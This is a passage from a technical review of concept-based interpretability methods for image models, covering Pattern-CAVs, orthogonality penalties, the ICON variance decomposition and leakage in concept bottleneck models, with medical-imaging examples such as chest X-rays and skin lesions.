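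They also used the directions to retrain models that had learned a shortcut. For VGG-16 on the skin images, adding a timestamp to every test image cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.28. Penalising the model's sensitivity along a classifier's direction raised this to at most 0.37. Using the Pattern-CAV instead raised it to 0.69 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images only to 0.80. The advantage was much smaller for a vision transformer, where the best classifier direction gave 0.72 and the Pattern-CAV 0.73.

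These tests show that the method works well despite noise and unrelated features, but only the diagnosis regularly accompanied the planted feature in them. When another concept also accompanies the feature, the difference of means includes that concept, as the two-concept model shows. *ICON decomposition* found that a Pattern-CAV still assigned about 9% of the total importance to an artefact that the network had never seen in training. Balancing removes the error due to correlation, and the Pattern-CAV removes the error due to unrelated noise. In the two-concept model, combining them gives the correct direction at any noise level, given enough images.

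### A penalty on similar directions

Erogullari and colleagues start from Pattern-CAVs and try to separate correlated concepts without changing the examples. They fit all the directions together and add a penalty for pairs that are not perpendicular. If the rows of the matrix $C$ are $n$ concept directions of length 1, the entries of $CC^\top$ are their cosine similarities. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I_n \rVert_F^2$$

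The first term is the Pattern-CAV's own error. The second is the sum of squared differences between the table of similarities and the identity matrix $I_n$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is zero only if every pair of directions is perpendicular. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. With $\alpha = 0$ the directions remain ordinary Pattern-CAVs, and with a very large $\alpha$ they become perpendicular but lose their connection with the concepts.

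The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks on two image collections, CelebA and FunnyBirds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie", which are naturally correlated. In FunnyBirds, a correlation was introduced deliberately. Of the birds with a particular beak, 70% were given the same type of tail, and the rest were split equally between two other tails. If the four beak types are equally common, the correlation between that beak and its usual tail is about 0.53.

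They measured the orthogonality of each concept as 1 minus its average absolute cosine similarity with the others. After 300 rounds of training, it was close to 1 in every experiment. The average AUC usually rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. The change in AUC varied by concept. In VGG-16 on CelebA, the AUC improved most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". When they varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave perpendicular directions without lowering the average AUC. Much larger values lowered it steeply.

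Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed separating concepts geometrically in 2020, with a method called concept whitening. During training, a special layer removes the correlations between activations and rotates them so that each labelled concept lines up with one axis. This changes the network, so the method cannot audit a model that a hospital already uses as it stands. Correlated findings are also a problem, because axes that tracked oedema and effusion exactly would be correlated, which whitening forbids. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) cites Chen and colleagues for the same assumption and applies it without concept labels, by extracting perpendicular directions from a trained network's activations.

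### Are perpendicular directions the right ones?

The two-concept model is a favourable case for this approach because its true directions are perpendicular. With a correlation of 0.6, the differences of means are $(1, 2.4)$ and $(0.6, 4)$, only 14° apart. A researcher could turn both away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular, or trust the stronger second direction and make the first perpendicular to it.

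| Direction for the first concept | Angle from the correct direction | Effect of second concept divided by effect of first | Ordinary AUC | AUC, second concept held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 67° | 9.6 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Both turned equally | 29° | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| First made perpendicular to second | 9° | −0.6 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Correct | 0° | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Turning both directions equally makes them perpendicular and raises the ordinary AUC from 0.83 to 0.87, but the first direction still responds more than twice as strongly to the wrong concept. The orthogonality penalty doesn't reflect this, since it is zero for any two perpendicular directions in the plane. Only the other term in the loss can favor one perpendicular pair over another, and that term is computed from the correlated examples.

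The third row is much closer to the truth but overcorrects, so adding the second concept lowers the score for the first. It also has the lowest ordinary AUC. Erogullari and colleagues use the AUC to check that a direction still represents its concept, and suggest stopping when it falls too far. On correlated images, this rule could accept the second row and reject the third. When the second concept is held constant, both rows have a higher AUC than the difference of means.

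FunnyBirds would allow a direct test, because its makers can change a bird's tail without changing its beak. Pahde and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in this way to measure the true directions, whereas Erogullari and colleagues relied on orthogonality and AUC. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) reports that how fully a set of directions captured a concept did not predict how well it separated that concept from others.

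### When the network's own directions overlap

A network may represent two findings with vectors that are not perpendicular. Suppose the first finding moves the representation by $(1, 0)$ and the second by $(0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A penalty that makes these vectors perpendicular has to change at least one of them, even though both are correct.

Two features can change independently even if their directions are not orthogonal, because a network can use one vector to add a feature and a different vector to measure it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for wanting orthogonal directions, which is that features can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal. This is true if the same vector both adds a feature and measures it. In the example, a detector with weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ responds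 to the first finding and ignores the second, and a detector with weights $(0, 1)$ does the reverse. Each finding can change without affecting the other's detector, although the two vectors that add the findings are not orthogonal and neither are the two detectors.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore requires each concept's detector to be perpendicular to the vectors that add the other concepts instead, and allows the detectors to overlap. How well this constraint works depends on how accurately those vectors are estimated. If a researcher estimates them from the differences of means in the two-concept model, the detector for the first concept is about 9° off (third row of the table above).

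Two papers give theoretical arguments for perpendicular concept directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives them for models whose concept classifiers remain correct on new combinations of concepts. If changing one concept never alters the score for another, and each change moves the representation along that concept's own classifier weights, then the weights for different concepts must be perpendicular. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that concepts should be defined by perpendicular effects rather than statistical independence, so two correlated findings could still have perpendicular directions. These arguments apply to models with particular properties, which a network trained on few images of oedema without an effusion may lack. The purpose of an audit is often to test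 whether the network can handle that combination.

Evidence from language models suggests that similar directions can be distinct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) fitted 1,036 concept directions in the language model Qwen3-8B and two others. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, compared with a median of 0.163 across all other concepts. Making one of this pair perpendicular to the other would remove two thirds of its length. Directions fitted to separate halves of the example stories agreed well enough to show that such similar directions differed by more than sampling noise. This agreement does not show that either direction isolates its concept, since both halves would contain the same correlations.

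Choosing between the possible directions is even harder without labels. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues argue in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that a method for discovering concepts should provably recover known ones. Requiring only that the directions be perpendicular does not guarantee this, because rotating a perpendicular set of directions produces another perpendicular set.

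### Targeted pairs and steering

Because not every pair of concepts needs the same treatment, Erogullari and colleagues include a targeted version of their method. It multiplies the difference for selected pairs by a factor $\beta$ before squaring it, so $\beta = 100$ makes a pair count 10,000 times as much as the others. A value below 1 relaxes the constraint. On chest X-rays, a researcher could separate oedema from effusion while placing little constraint on consolidation and lung opacity.

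This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to choose which pairs to separate. Erogullari and colleagues suggest the pairs with the highest correlations or cosine similarities. That rule could select oedema and effusion, which should be separated if their similarity came from fitting. It would also select consolidation and opacity, whose similarity should be kept because it follows from their definitions.

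Their stronger reply is that the new directions work better in use. In one test, they added the "necktie" direction to the representations of portraits in an autoencoder, which can turn the altered representations back into images. In the examples they show, the original direction added a moustache and glasses along with the necktie, while the perpendicular direction added only the necktie. An AUC cannot provide this kind of evidence, although a few pictures do not show how often this result holds.

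The other test removed a shortcut. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits with blond hair and 0.5% of the rest, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also put a white box on half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from the network's representations slightly improved accuracy on images that all had timestamps, but greatly reduced it on unaltered ones. Subtracting the perpendicular direction gave good accuracy on both. In heat maps, the original direction responded to both the timestamp and the box, while the perpendicular one responded mainly to the timestamp.

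The result is a practical gain, but the accuracy figures provide little information about the box. If about 15% of the portraits show blond hair, the timestamp has a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the box and nearly 0.6 with blond hair. Removing the original direction therefore probably removed much of what the network needed to recognise blond hair. "Blond hair" was also one of the 40 labelled attributes, so the penalty pushed the timestamp direction away from it. Good accuracy shows that removing the new direction preserves information about blond hair, but this can happen even if the new direction is not the timestamp's true direction.

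*ICON decomposition*, which shares two authors with this work, describes forcing concept directions to be orthogonal as a fix for one symptom. A medical version of the shortcut test could measure more than overall accuracy. Researchers could subtract the oedema direction from a chest X-ray model, then count how many cases of oedema it still detects in patients without an effusion and how many effusions it still detects in patients without oedema. If the direction represents only oedema, subtracting it should lower the first count and leave the second almost unchanged.

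## Can one concept be scored while the others are held fixed?

Researchers usually fit a probe or a concept direction for one concept at a time, so a correlated concept can affect the result unnoticed. Statisticians deal with correlated variables by putting them all into the same regression. For an image model, this means predicting the activations from the labels of all the concepts and the diagnosis, whereas a probe predicts a label from the activations. The regression then shows how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains once the others are known.

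### Marginal and partial R²

For a single activation, $R^2$ is the share of its variance across images that a linear regression on the concept labels explains. A concept's marginal $R^2$ comes from a regression on that concept alone. Its partial $R^2$ is the amount by which $R^2$ falls when the researcher drops the concept from the regression on all of them:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}(c_k) = R^2(\text{all concepts}) - R^2(\text{all except } c_k)$$

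*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) calls this quantity, which has several names, the squared semipartial correlation. For a layer with many activations, the researcher scales them to the same variance and averages the results.

Suppose an activation equals concept 2 exactly, and concept 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with concept 2. Concept 1 alone explains $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the activation's variance. Once concept 2 is in the regression, no variance is left to explain, so concept 1 has a partial $R^2$ of zero.

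| Way of dividing the variance | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Partial R² | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Sequential, concept 1 entered first | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Sequential, concept 2 entered first | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley (average over both orders) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The methods differ in how they treat the 0.36 that either concept could explain. Marginal $R^2$ counts it twice and partial $R^2$ leaves it out. Sequential allocation enters the concepts one by one and credits each with the increase in $R^2$, so the shared part goes to whichever concept enters first. The Shapley method averages these increases over all orders, which splits the shared part and gives concept 1 some credit it should not get here.

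Partial $R^2$ can miss important concepts when the concepts are strongly correlated. If the correlation between the concepts were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the partial $R^2$ of concept 2 would be under 0.10, even though concept 2 and the activation are identical.

### How ICON divides the variance

*ICON decomposition* (ICON is short for "independent canonical concepts") applies sequential allocation to whole layers. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues published it in August 2026. The researcher needs an auditing dataset with labels for every concept and for the diagnosis. The first step is to scale each label and each activation to mean 0 and variance 1.

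The next step is partial least squares, a method for relating two large tables of numbers. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with one row per image, and $C$ the table of labels. The method looks for a weighted combination of activations and a weighted combination of labels that vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\; Cv), \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

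For chest X-rays, the label combination might be mostly effusion with some oedema. The method then subtracts from each table the part explained by that table's own combination, and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair contributes less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The combinations of activations it finds are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added.

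Each label combination still mixes correlated concepts, so ICON has to divide the credit. For pair $i$, it ranks the concepts by their squared weights in $v_i$. It then regresses the activation combination on the top-ranked concept, adds the next one, and so on. If $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the variance that concept $k$ adds when its turn comes, the concept's importance is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \Delta_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

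where $\gamma_i$ converts the variance of combination $i$ back into variance of the original activations. Whatever remains is the unexplained share, and together with the importances it adds up to 1.

In the small case above, the squared weights are 0.26 for concept 1 and 0.74 for concept 2. Concept 2 therefore enters first and explains everything, so concept 1 gets a score of zero.

Credit can go to the diagnosis as well as to the concepts. The diagnosis is a proxy for unlabelled signs of the disease, and including it prevents a concept from getting credit merely for being common among patients who have the disease.

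### A simulation with a known answer

Rane and colleagues tested their method on ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of coloured shapes according to causal rules the researcher chooses. Of 100 labelled concepts, 15 changed something in the image, and two of those also influenced the diagnosis. Another 60 had no effect on the image but correlated at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that did. The other 25 were unrelated to the image's content. The true sign of disease was another image feature with no label.

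They trained 90 networks to predict the diagnosis, with an average accuracy of 76%. For each network, they scored 30 randomly chosen concepts on 500 images. The correct importance of a concept was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing the concept in the causal rules. To measure the error, they scaled the scores and the correct importances to each add up to 1, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between them. An error of 0.2 means a fifth of the total importance was assigned to the wrong concepts.

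| Layer | ICON's error | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a relevant one increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. Partial $R^2$ also gave steady scores, but even at zero correlation it gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did.

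Chance probably explains much of that excess. If 100 unrelated concepts enter a regression on 500 images, they explain about 20% of an activation's variance by chance. ICON concentrates on combinations of activations that the concepts explain well, which leaves less room for accidental fits. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, whereas partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to do as well in the second-to-last layer. This is an advantage in medicine, where few collections have thousands of images labelled for every concept. At the logit, where there is only one number to explain, ordinary regression was slightly more accurate.

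Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair to probes and TCAV, whose scores are not shares of variance. More importantly, the simulation favours ICON because the 15 concepts that affect the images are independent of each other. When several concepts are correlated, only one of them changes the image, so it is right to give the shared variance to the strongest concept. Oedema and effusion are also correlated, but both change the radiograph, so the same policy is not necessarily right for them.

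### Planted artefacts in skin images

The second experiment used ISIC 2019, the collection on which Nicolson and colleagues had trained their melanoma classifier. The re-analysis had lacked a known answer, so Rane and colleagues planted artefacts to provide one. They removed the 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, added an artificial lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a separate VGG-16 on each of the ten versions. The lens became a stronger shortcut as it became more common. Its presence in the test images raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with it in 10% of melanomas, and by 7.0 points for the one trained with it in 90%.

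The audit used the same images for all ten networks, and 10% of the melanomas in those images had a lens. ICON's importance score for the lens at the logit rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut grew stronger. Importance scores in this experiment leave out the unexplained variance.

Two further tests checked for false alarms. The network trained without the lens should not rely on it, however often the lens appears with melanoma in the auditing images. As that correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON gave the lens less than 1% in each of the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. TCAV scores stayed high with both ordinary directions and the Pattern-CAV, which Rane and colleagues call CAV-signal.

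For the other false-alarm test, they added a timestamp to images with a lens, so that the correlation was between two artefacts. None of the networks had been trained on timestamps. ICON again stayed below 1%, but TCAV with ordinary directions ranged from 0.5% to 11% across auditing sets.

It also helped to track how much of the variance the lens explained at each layer. It explained some in the early layers of every network, because it was visible in the images. In the network trained without the lens, this share had faded by the fourth layer before the logits. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, the share remained large through to the output.

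These tests assume that a network cannot depend on an artefact absent from its training data. But an unfamiliar object can still change the output, for example by covering part of the mole. Rane and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing the clean network's output for each image with and without the lens.

The design also has a gap, because the ICON paper tests for false alarms at correlations of up to 0.95 but measures the real shortcut only at 0.30. Suppose a network's logit is 0.6 times the true diagnosis plus 0.4 times the artefact, with both scaled to variance 1. If the two have a correlation of 0.30 in the auditing images, ICON credits the artefact with 22% of the logit's variance. For the same network at a correlation of 0.94, it credits the artefact with only 2%, because the diagnosis enters first and is credited with the variance they share. A hospital that audits a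 model on images resembling the model's training data could therefore miss a shortcut that is closely correlated with the disease.

### Two audits of brain MRI models

In the third experiment, which had no known answer, Rane and colleagues used scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with 30 concepts, from blood pressure and income to the position of the scanner table.

One network was trained to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When measured with ICON, sex explained about 40% of the variance in the network's output, and the diagnosis label added almost nothing beyond that. Sex also ranked highly when measured with probes, but body mass index, past addiction and drinking itself received substantial scores too.

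Sex had a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking in this group. With two classes of about equal size, a network that recognised only sex would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than this network. Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a group chosen so that sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Both figures support ICON's explanation, but retraining produces a different network, so testing the original network on the sex-balanced group would be a more direct check. The 3.3 points above 50% may be a weak sign of drinking in the brain, though with about 1,200 test participants, much of the difference could be due to chance.

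The other network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that the difference between predicted and actual age, called the brain-age gap, reveals accelerated ageing. The gap would be a less reliable sign of ageing if the predictions depended on the scanner or on social circumstances. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to actual age and at most 0.4% to any other concept, and left about 22% unexplained. Probes ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, income and blood pressure highest after age.

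The 77% adds little to what the network's accuracy already shows. The output is a single number and age has the highest correlation with it, so age enters first and its share is the squared correlation between predicted and actual age. The network's $R^2$ for predicting age, 0.75, is nearly the same quantity. If the network estimated age partly from a shortcut correlated with age, ICON would attribute most of the shortcut's contribution to age. The unexplained 22% includes the brain-age gap, so it does not necessarily mean that an important concept is missing from the list.

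Because of this, much of the evidence has to come from the independent checks. Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight different concepts in all. To see whether the network used a concept as a stand-in for age, they compared the network's errors on the test sets from the previous section, where the concept is unrelated to age, with its errors on ordinary sets with the same ages. For the six concepts that allowed this comparison, the average error changed by less than 0.07 years (about 25 days), and none of the changes was significant. The comparison was impossible for the concept each method ranked highest after age, which was employment status for the probes and scan date for ICON.

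The second check was a conditional independence test on 3,738 participants. It predicts both the network's output and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then asks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Three concepts passed the significance threshold:

| Concept | ICON importance (rank) | Probe rank | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% (1) | below 5 | < 0.001 |
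| Reaction time | 0.1% (2) | 3 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% (3) | below 5 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% (4) | below 5 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% (5) | 5 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 4 | 0.011 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 2 | 0.44 |

The three significant concepts are ICON's top three, which Rane and colleagues take as a sign that even its small scores reflect real dependence. The match looks closer than the evidence justifies, because blood pressure only narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.0063 and ICON's second- to fifth-ranked concepts have the same rounded score. It is more convincing that the probes' top two concepts were not significant. A significant result also does not prove that a concept is a shortcut. People with slow reactions may have brains that really look older for their age, which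 is what the brain-age gap is supposed to detect.

### When both concepts matter

No method can determine from the data alone which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and present their rule as a screening convention that reduces false alarms, though in doing so it can miss concepts that matter.

Suppose a logit is the sum of two concepts with a correlation of 0.6. Both contribute equally, but if variance is allocated sequentially, the concept entered first gets 80% and the other gets 20%. In a finite set of images, sampling error determines which one enters first. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), rejects sequential allocation for this reason, except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order, and warns that letting the data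 choose the order can produce quite arbitrary results.

The rule disadvantages weak concepts most. In the two-concept model from earlier sections, the second concept is four times as strong as the first. After scaling, the first concept causes 20% of the variance that the two produce. The next table shows how five methods divide that variance, given unlimited data and no diagnosis label.

| Method | First concept | Second concept |
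|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 80% |
| Marginal R² | 36% | 64% |
| Shapley | 31% | 69% |
| Partial R² | 20% | 80% |
| ICON | 3% | 97% |
| Proportional marginal variance decomposition | 20% | 80% |

ICON almost erases the first concept when the probe for that concept mostly detected the second, even though the first concept has its own axis. For example, early oedema could disappear from the results of a chest X-ray audit because effusions are more conspicuous.

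Feldman's 2005 method, in the last row, also averages over orders but gives more weight to those in which the strongest variables come first. A concept that adds nothing once the others are known gets zero, and in the example with two equal concepts each gets half. The method therefore gives sensible answers in all three constructed cases. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) extends the idea to data that need not follow a linear model. Rane and colleagues did not include it among their seven alternatives, so its performance on a few hundred images is unknown. It also takes a lot of computation, since 30 concepts have more than a billion subsets.

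Even a correct score of zero can mislead if one concept causes another. Suppose a network's output depends only on brain size, and sex influences brain size. A regression that includes both would attribute the output entirely to brain size, even though the output would differ between men and women. Grömping (2007) makes this point in general terms and concludes that a zero share is unreasonable for a variable that acts through the others. An auditor worried about bias would want to know about the influence of sex as well.

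### Explained variance is not the same as use

Much of the variance in a network's layer can come from something that barely affects the network's output. In ToyBrains, the 13 concepts that appeared in the image but had nothing to do with the diagnosis accounted for 72–84% of the true importance in the third-to-last layer, but 1–2% at the logit.

The reverse also happens. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of yes-or-no inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The networks learned to report both perfectly. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature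 explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

The network used both features. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the representation along the difference of means for one feature, the answer for that feature flipped without changing the other answer, unless the step was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller step. A low share of variance therefore doesn't mean a concept has little influence on the output.

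Which concept accounts for the most variance also depends on the type of network. When the same researchers trained image networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture, colour accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape did in ResNets. ICON puts two architectures on the same scale, but their scores may differ even if they use the same concepts to the same extent.

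Rare findings get especially low importance scores. If a finding appears in a share $p$ of the images and shifts an activation by $s$, it contributes $s^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance. A finding in 1% of images therefore contributes about 25 times less than one in half of them, if both shift the activation by the same amount. A collapsed lung could determine the output for every patient who has one and still have a tiny importance score.

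The logit is the best place to check whether a model uses a concept, because anything that changes the logit changes the model's answer. But even there, ICON only measures associations. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers and confirming whatever ICON flags with a separate test.

### Missing concepts and poor labels

A regression can hold a concept fixed only if someone has labelled it. If the researcher leaves concept 2 out of the small example at the start of this section, concept 1 scores 0.36, the same as its marginal $R^2$. Similarly, a model that relies on chest drains may appear to rely on the collapsed lung if the auditing dataset has no label for drains.

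The unexplained share should reveal this, since it would be 0.64 in that case. But in real networks the share is usually large anyway. In the skin experiment, it was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer that Rane and colleagues examined, both in the clean network and in one with the planted shortcut. The share combines missing concepts with concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, which ICON cannot capture, and it does not show what is missing.

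Labelling errors cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose again that the activation equals concept 2 and each concept appears in half of the images, but 10% of the labels for concept 2 are wrong at random. ICON then attributes about 6% of the variance to concept 1, because concept 1 helps to correct for the faulty labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong, concept 1 predicts the activation better than the labels for concept 2 do, so ICON enters it first and attributes 36% of the variance to it and only 11% to concept 2. Concepts with unreliable labels, such as an atypical pigment network, could lose credit to correlated concepts that are easier to label.

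No other research group appears to have published a replication of ICON by early October 2026. The Berlin institute BIFOLD dates *ICON decomposition* to 31 August 2026, so there has been little time for one. Rane and colleagues themselves ran the checks on the brain models. Their code is public, and anyone can download the ISIC images or regenerate ToyBrains. None of the three experiments tested ICON on a pair of correlated clinical findings, so a useful first extension would be to let two correlated concepts both change the ToyBrains images.

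## Do models that predict concepts first avoid the problem?

All the methods so far examine models that nobody designed around clinical concepts. A concept bottleneck model starts from the concepts. Its first part, the concept predictor $g$, turns an image $x$ into one number per labelled finding. Its second part, the head $f$, computes the diagnosis from those numbers alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

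In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that such a model could identify arthritis on X-rays by first predicting features like a narrowed joint space.

The design seems to make probing unnecessary. Each finding has its own output, so nobody has to look for it in a hidden layer, and the head receives only these outputs. If the head is linear, its weights show how much each finding counts toward the diagnosis. A clinician who disagrees with an output can also correct it, and the head then recomputes the diagnosis.

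A concept output is itself a probe, fitted to the same kind of labels. The main difference is that the network beneath it is trained too. If effusions are easier to see than oedema and the two usually occur together, training can make the oedema output detect effusions instead, as it can with an ordinary probe.

### When an output detects the wrong concept

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained concept predictors on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes and on photographs of German traffic signs. In one example, they removed the bill from a bird photograph. The outputs describing the bill stayed high, and two of them stayed high even when the whole head was missing.

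They also compared each output's accuracy on discordant images with its accuracy on the rest. For the bird images, accuracy on discordant images fell as the correlation between two attributes rose. For the traffic sign images, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images for the comparison.

The two kinds of test can disagree. The numbers 1 and 2 on traffic signs had a correlation of 0.64, and the output for "2" was less accurate on discordant images, which suggests that it relied on "1". But removing the 1 from a sign barely changed either output, while removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the outputs also relied on other features, which comparing two concepts at a time cannot reveal.

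Results were clearer on computer-generated images of 3D shapes. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together in training, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy on uncorrelated test images and the icosphere with 43.1%. If each test image contained two to four different shapes chosen at random, a model that reported an icosphere exactly when a torus was present would be right about the icosphere 44% of the time. The measured accuracy is close to this, so the icosphere output was probably detecting the torus.

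A correlation between two concepts could also reduce accuracy on others. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy fell to 45.1% for cubes and to 80.7% for cylinders, which were not part of the correlated pair. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 percentage points but did not change cube accuracy. Heidemann and colleagues gave discordant images more weight in the loss to improve accuracy on the correlated concepts.

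| Shape | Correlation with its partner | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, best weighting shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

If each shape appears in half of the images, 6% of the images contain only one of the two shapes at a correlation of 0.88, and 3% do at 0.94. Halving that share lowered the icosphere's score by more than 20 points, and weighting recovered less than half of the loss.

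### How graded outputs leak information

Even an output that detects the right concept can carry extra information. Suppose half of a set of chest X-rays show an opacity, and half of those patients, but no others, have pneumonia. A model's opacity output is 0.9 for patients with pneumonia, 0.6 for patients with an opacity from another cause, and 0.1 for everyone else. With a cut-off at 0.5, the output classifies every X-ray correctly for opacity. But the head can also diagnose pneumonia perfectly by checking whether the output exceeds 0.75.

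A clinician looks at an image with an opacity output of 0.6, agrees that there is an opacity, and sets the value to 1. The model then diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who does not have it, although the clinician only confirmed a correct finding.

Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it by minimising the diagnosis loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the concept loss. When $\lambda$ is small, improving the diagnosis lowers the total loss more than matching the concept outputs to their labels does.

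Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures of leakage using mutual information. The mutual information $I(a, b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and the entropy $H(b)$ is the total uncertainty about $b$. For concept $i$, the concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left\{\frac{I(y, \hat{c}_i) - I(y, c_i)}{H(y)},\; 0\right\}$$

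where $c_i$ is the true label and $\hat{c}_i$ the model's output. The subtraction matters because a useful finding should carry some information about the diagnosis. In the pneumonia example, the opacity label removes 38% of the uncertainty and the output removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison between two concepts. Let $S(a, b) = I(a, b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ be the information that two variables share, relative to their entropies. Then

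$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big\{S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j),\; 0\big\}$$

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look under a microscope) and stage (how far the cancer has spread). Doctors define and assess the two separately and need both to plan treatment. But grade and stage are correlated, so an output labelled "grade" may also contain information about stage. The paper uses this example only as motivation, and all its experiments use synthetic data.

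In one experiment on images of simple shapes, two models that differed only in $\lambda$ identified concepts and classes with an accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced all the concept outputs with the true labels, class accuracy did not change for the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ but fell by 67 percentage points for the model with $\lambda = 0.01$. Concept accuracy therefore cannot show whether correcting a model's concepts by hand is safe.

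Across six datasets, the accuracy lost in this way had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with concepts-task leakage and 0.48 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage. Both measures predicted the loss less well when the true concepts were correlated. For interconcept leakage, one reason may be that the maximum possible score falls as the concepts become more correlated, which is also when a model is most likely to substitute one concept for another. In the imaginary collection with 90 images of both oedema and effusion, 10 of each alone and 890 of neither, the two labels already share 73% of their information. A model whose oedema output exactly copied a perfect effusion output would therefore score only 0.27, the maximum possible.

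Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when they removed about a third of the concepts and when they used a linear head for a task that needed a more flexible one. Both conditions are common in medicine, where no list of findings is complete. The concept embedding model, a later design that represents each concept with a vector instead of a number, leaked in every setting they tried. Giving the concept labels more weight made each vector carry more information about the other concepts.

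The simplest fix is a hard bottleneck, in which each concept output is rounded to 0 or 1 and the head is trained separately on the true concept labels. The head is therefore trained on exactly the values a clinician would enter. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models, but their concepts were easy to recognise. Rounding also does not stop an oedema output from detecting effusions.

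### Should correcting one finding change the others?

If two findings usually occur together, a clinician who corrects one might want the model to reconsider the other. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) argue that models should capture such relationships better. They tested methods on handwritten digits, where each digit always had its own colour. A method passed if its vector for a digit was closest to its vector for that digit's colour. Ordinary concept directions always passed, while concept embedding models failed for 13% of the concepts.

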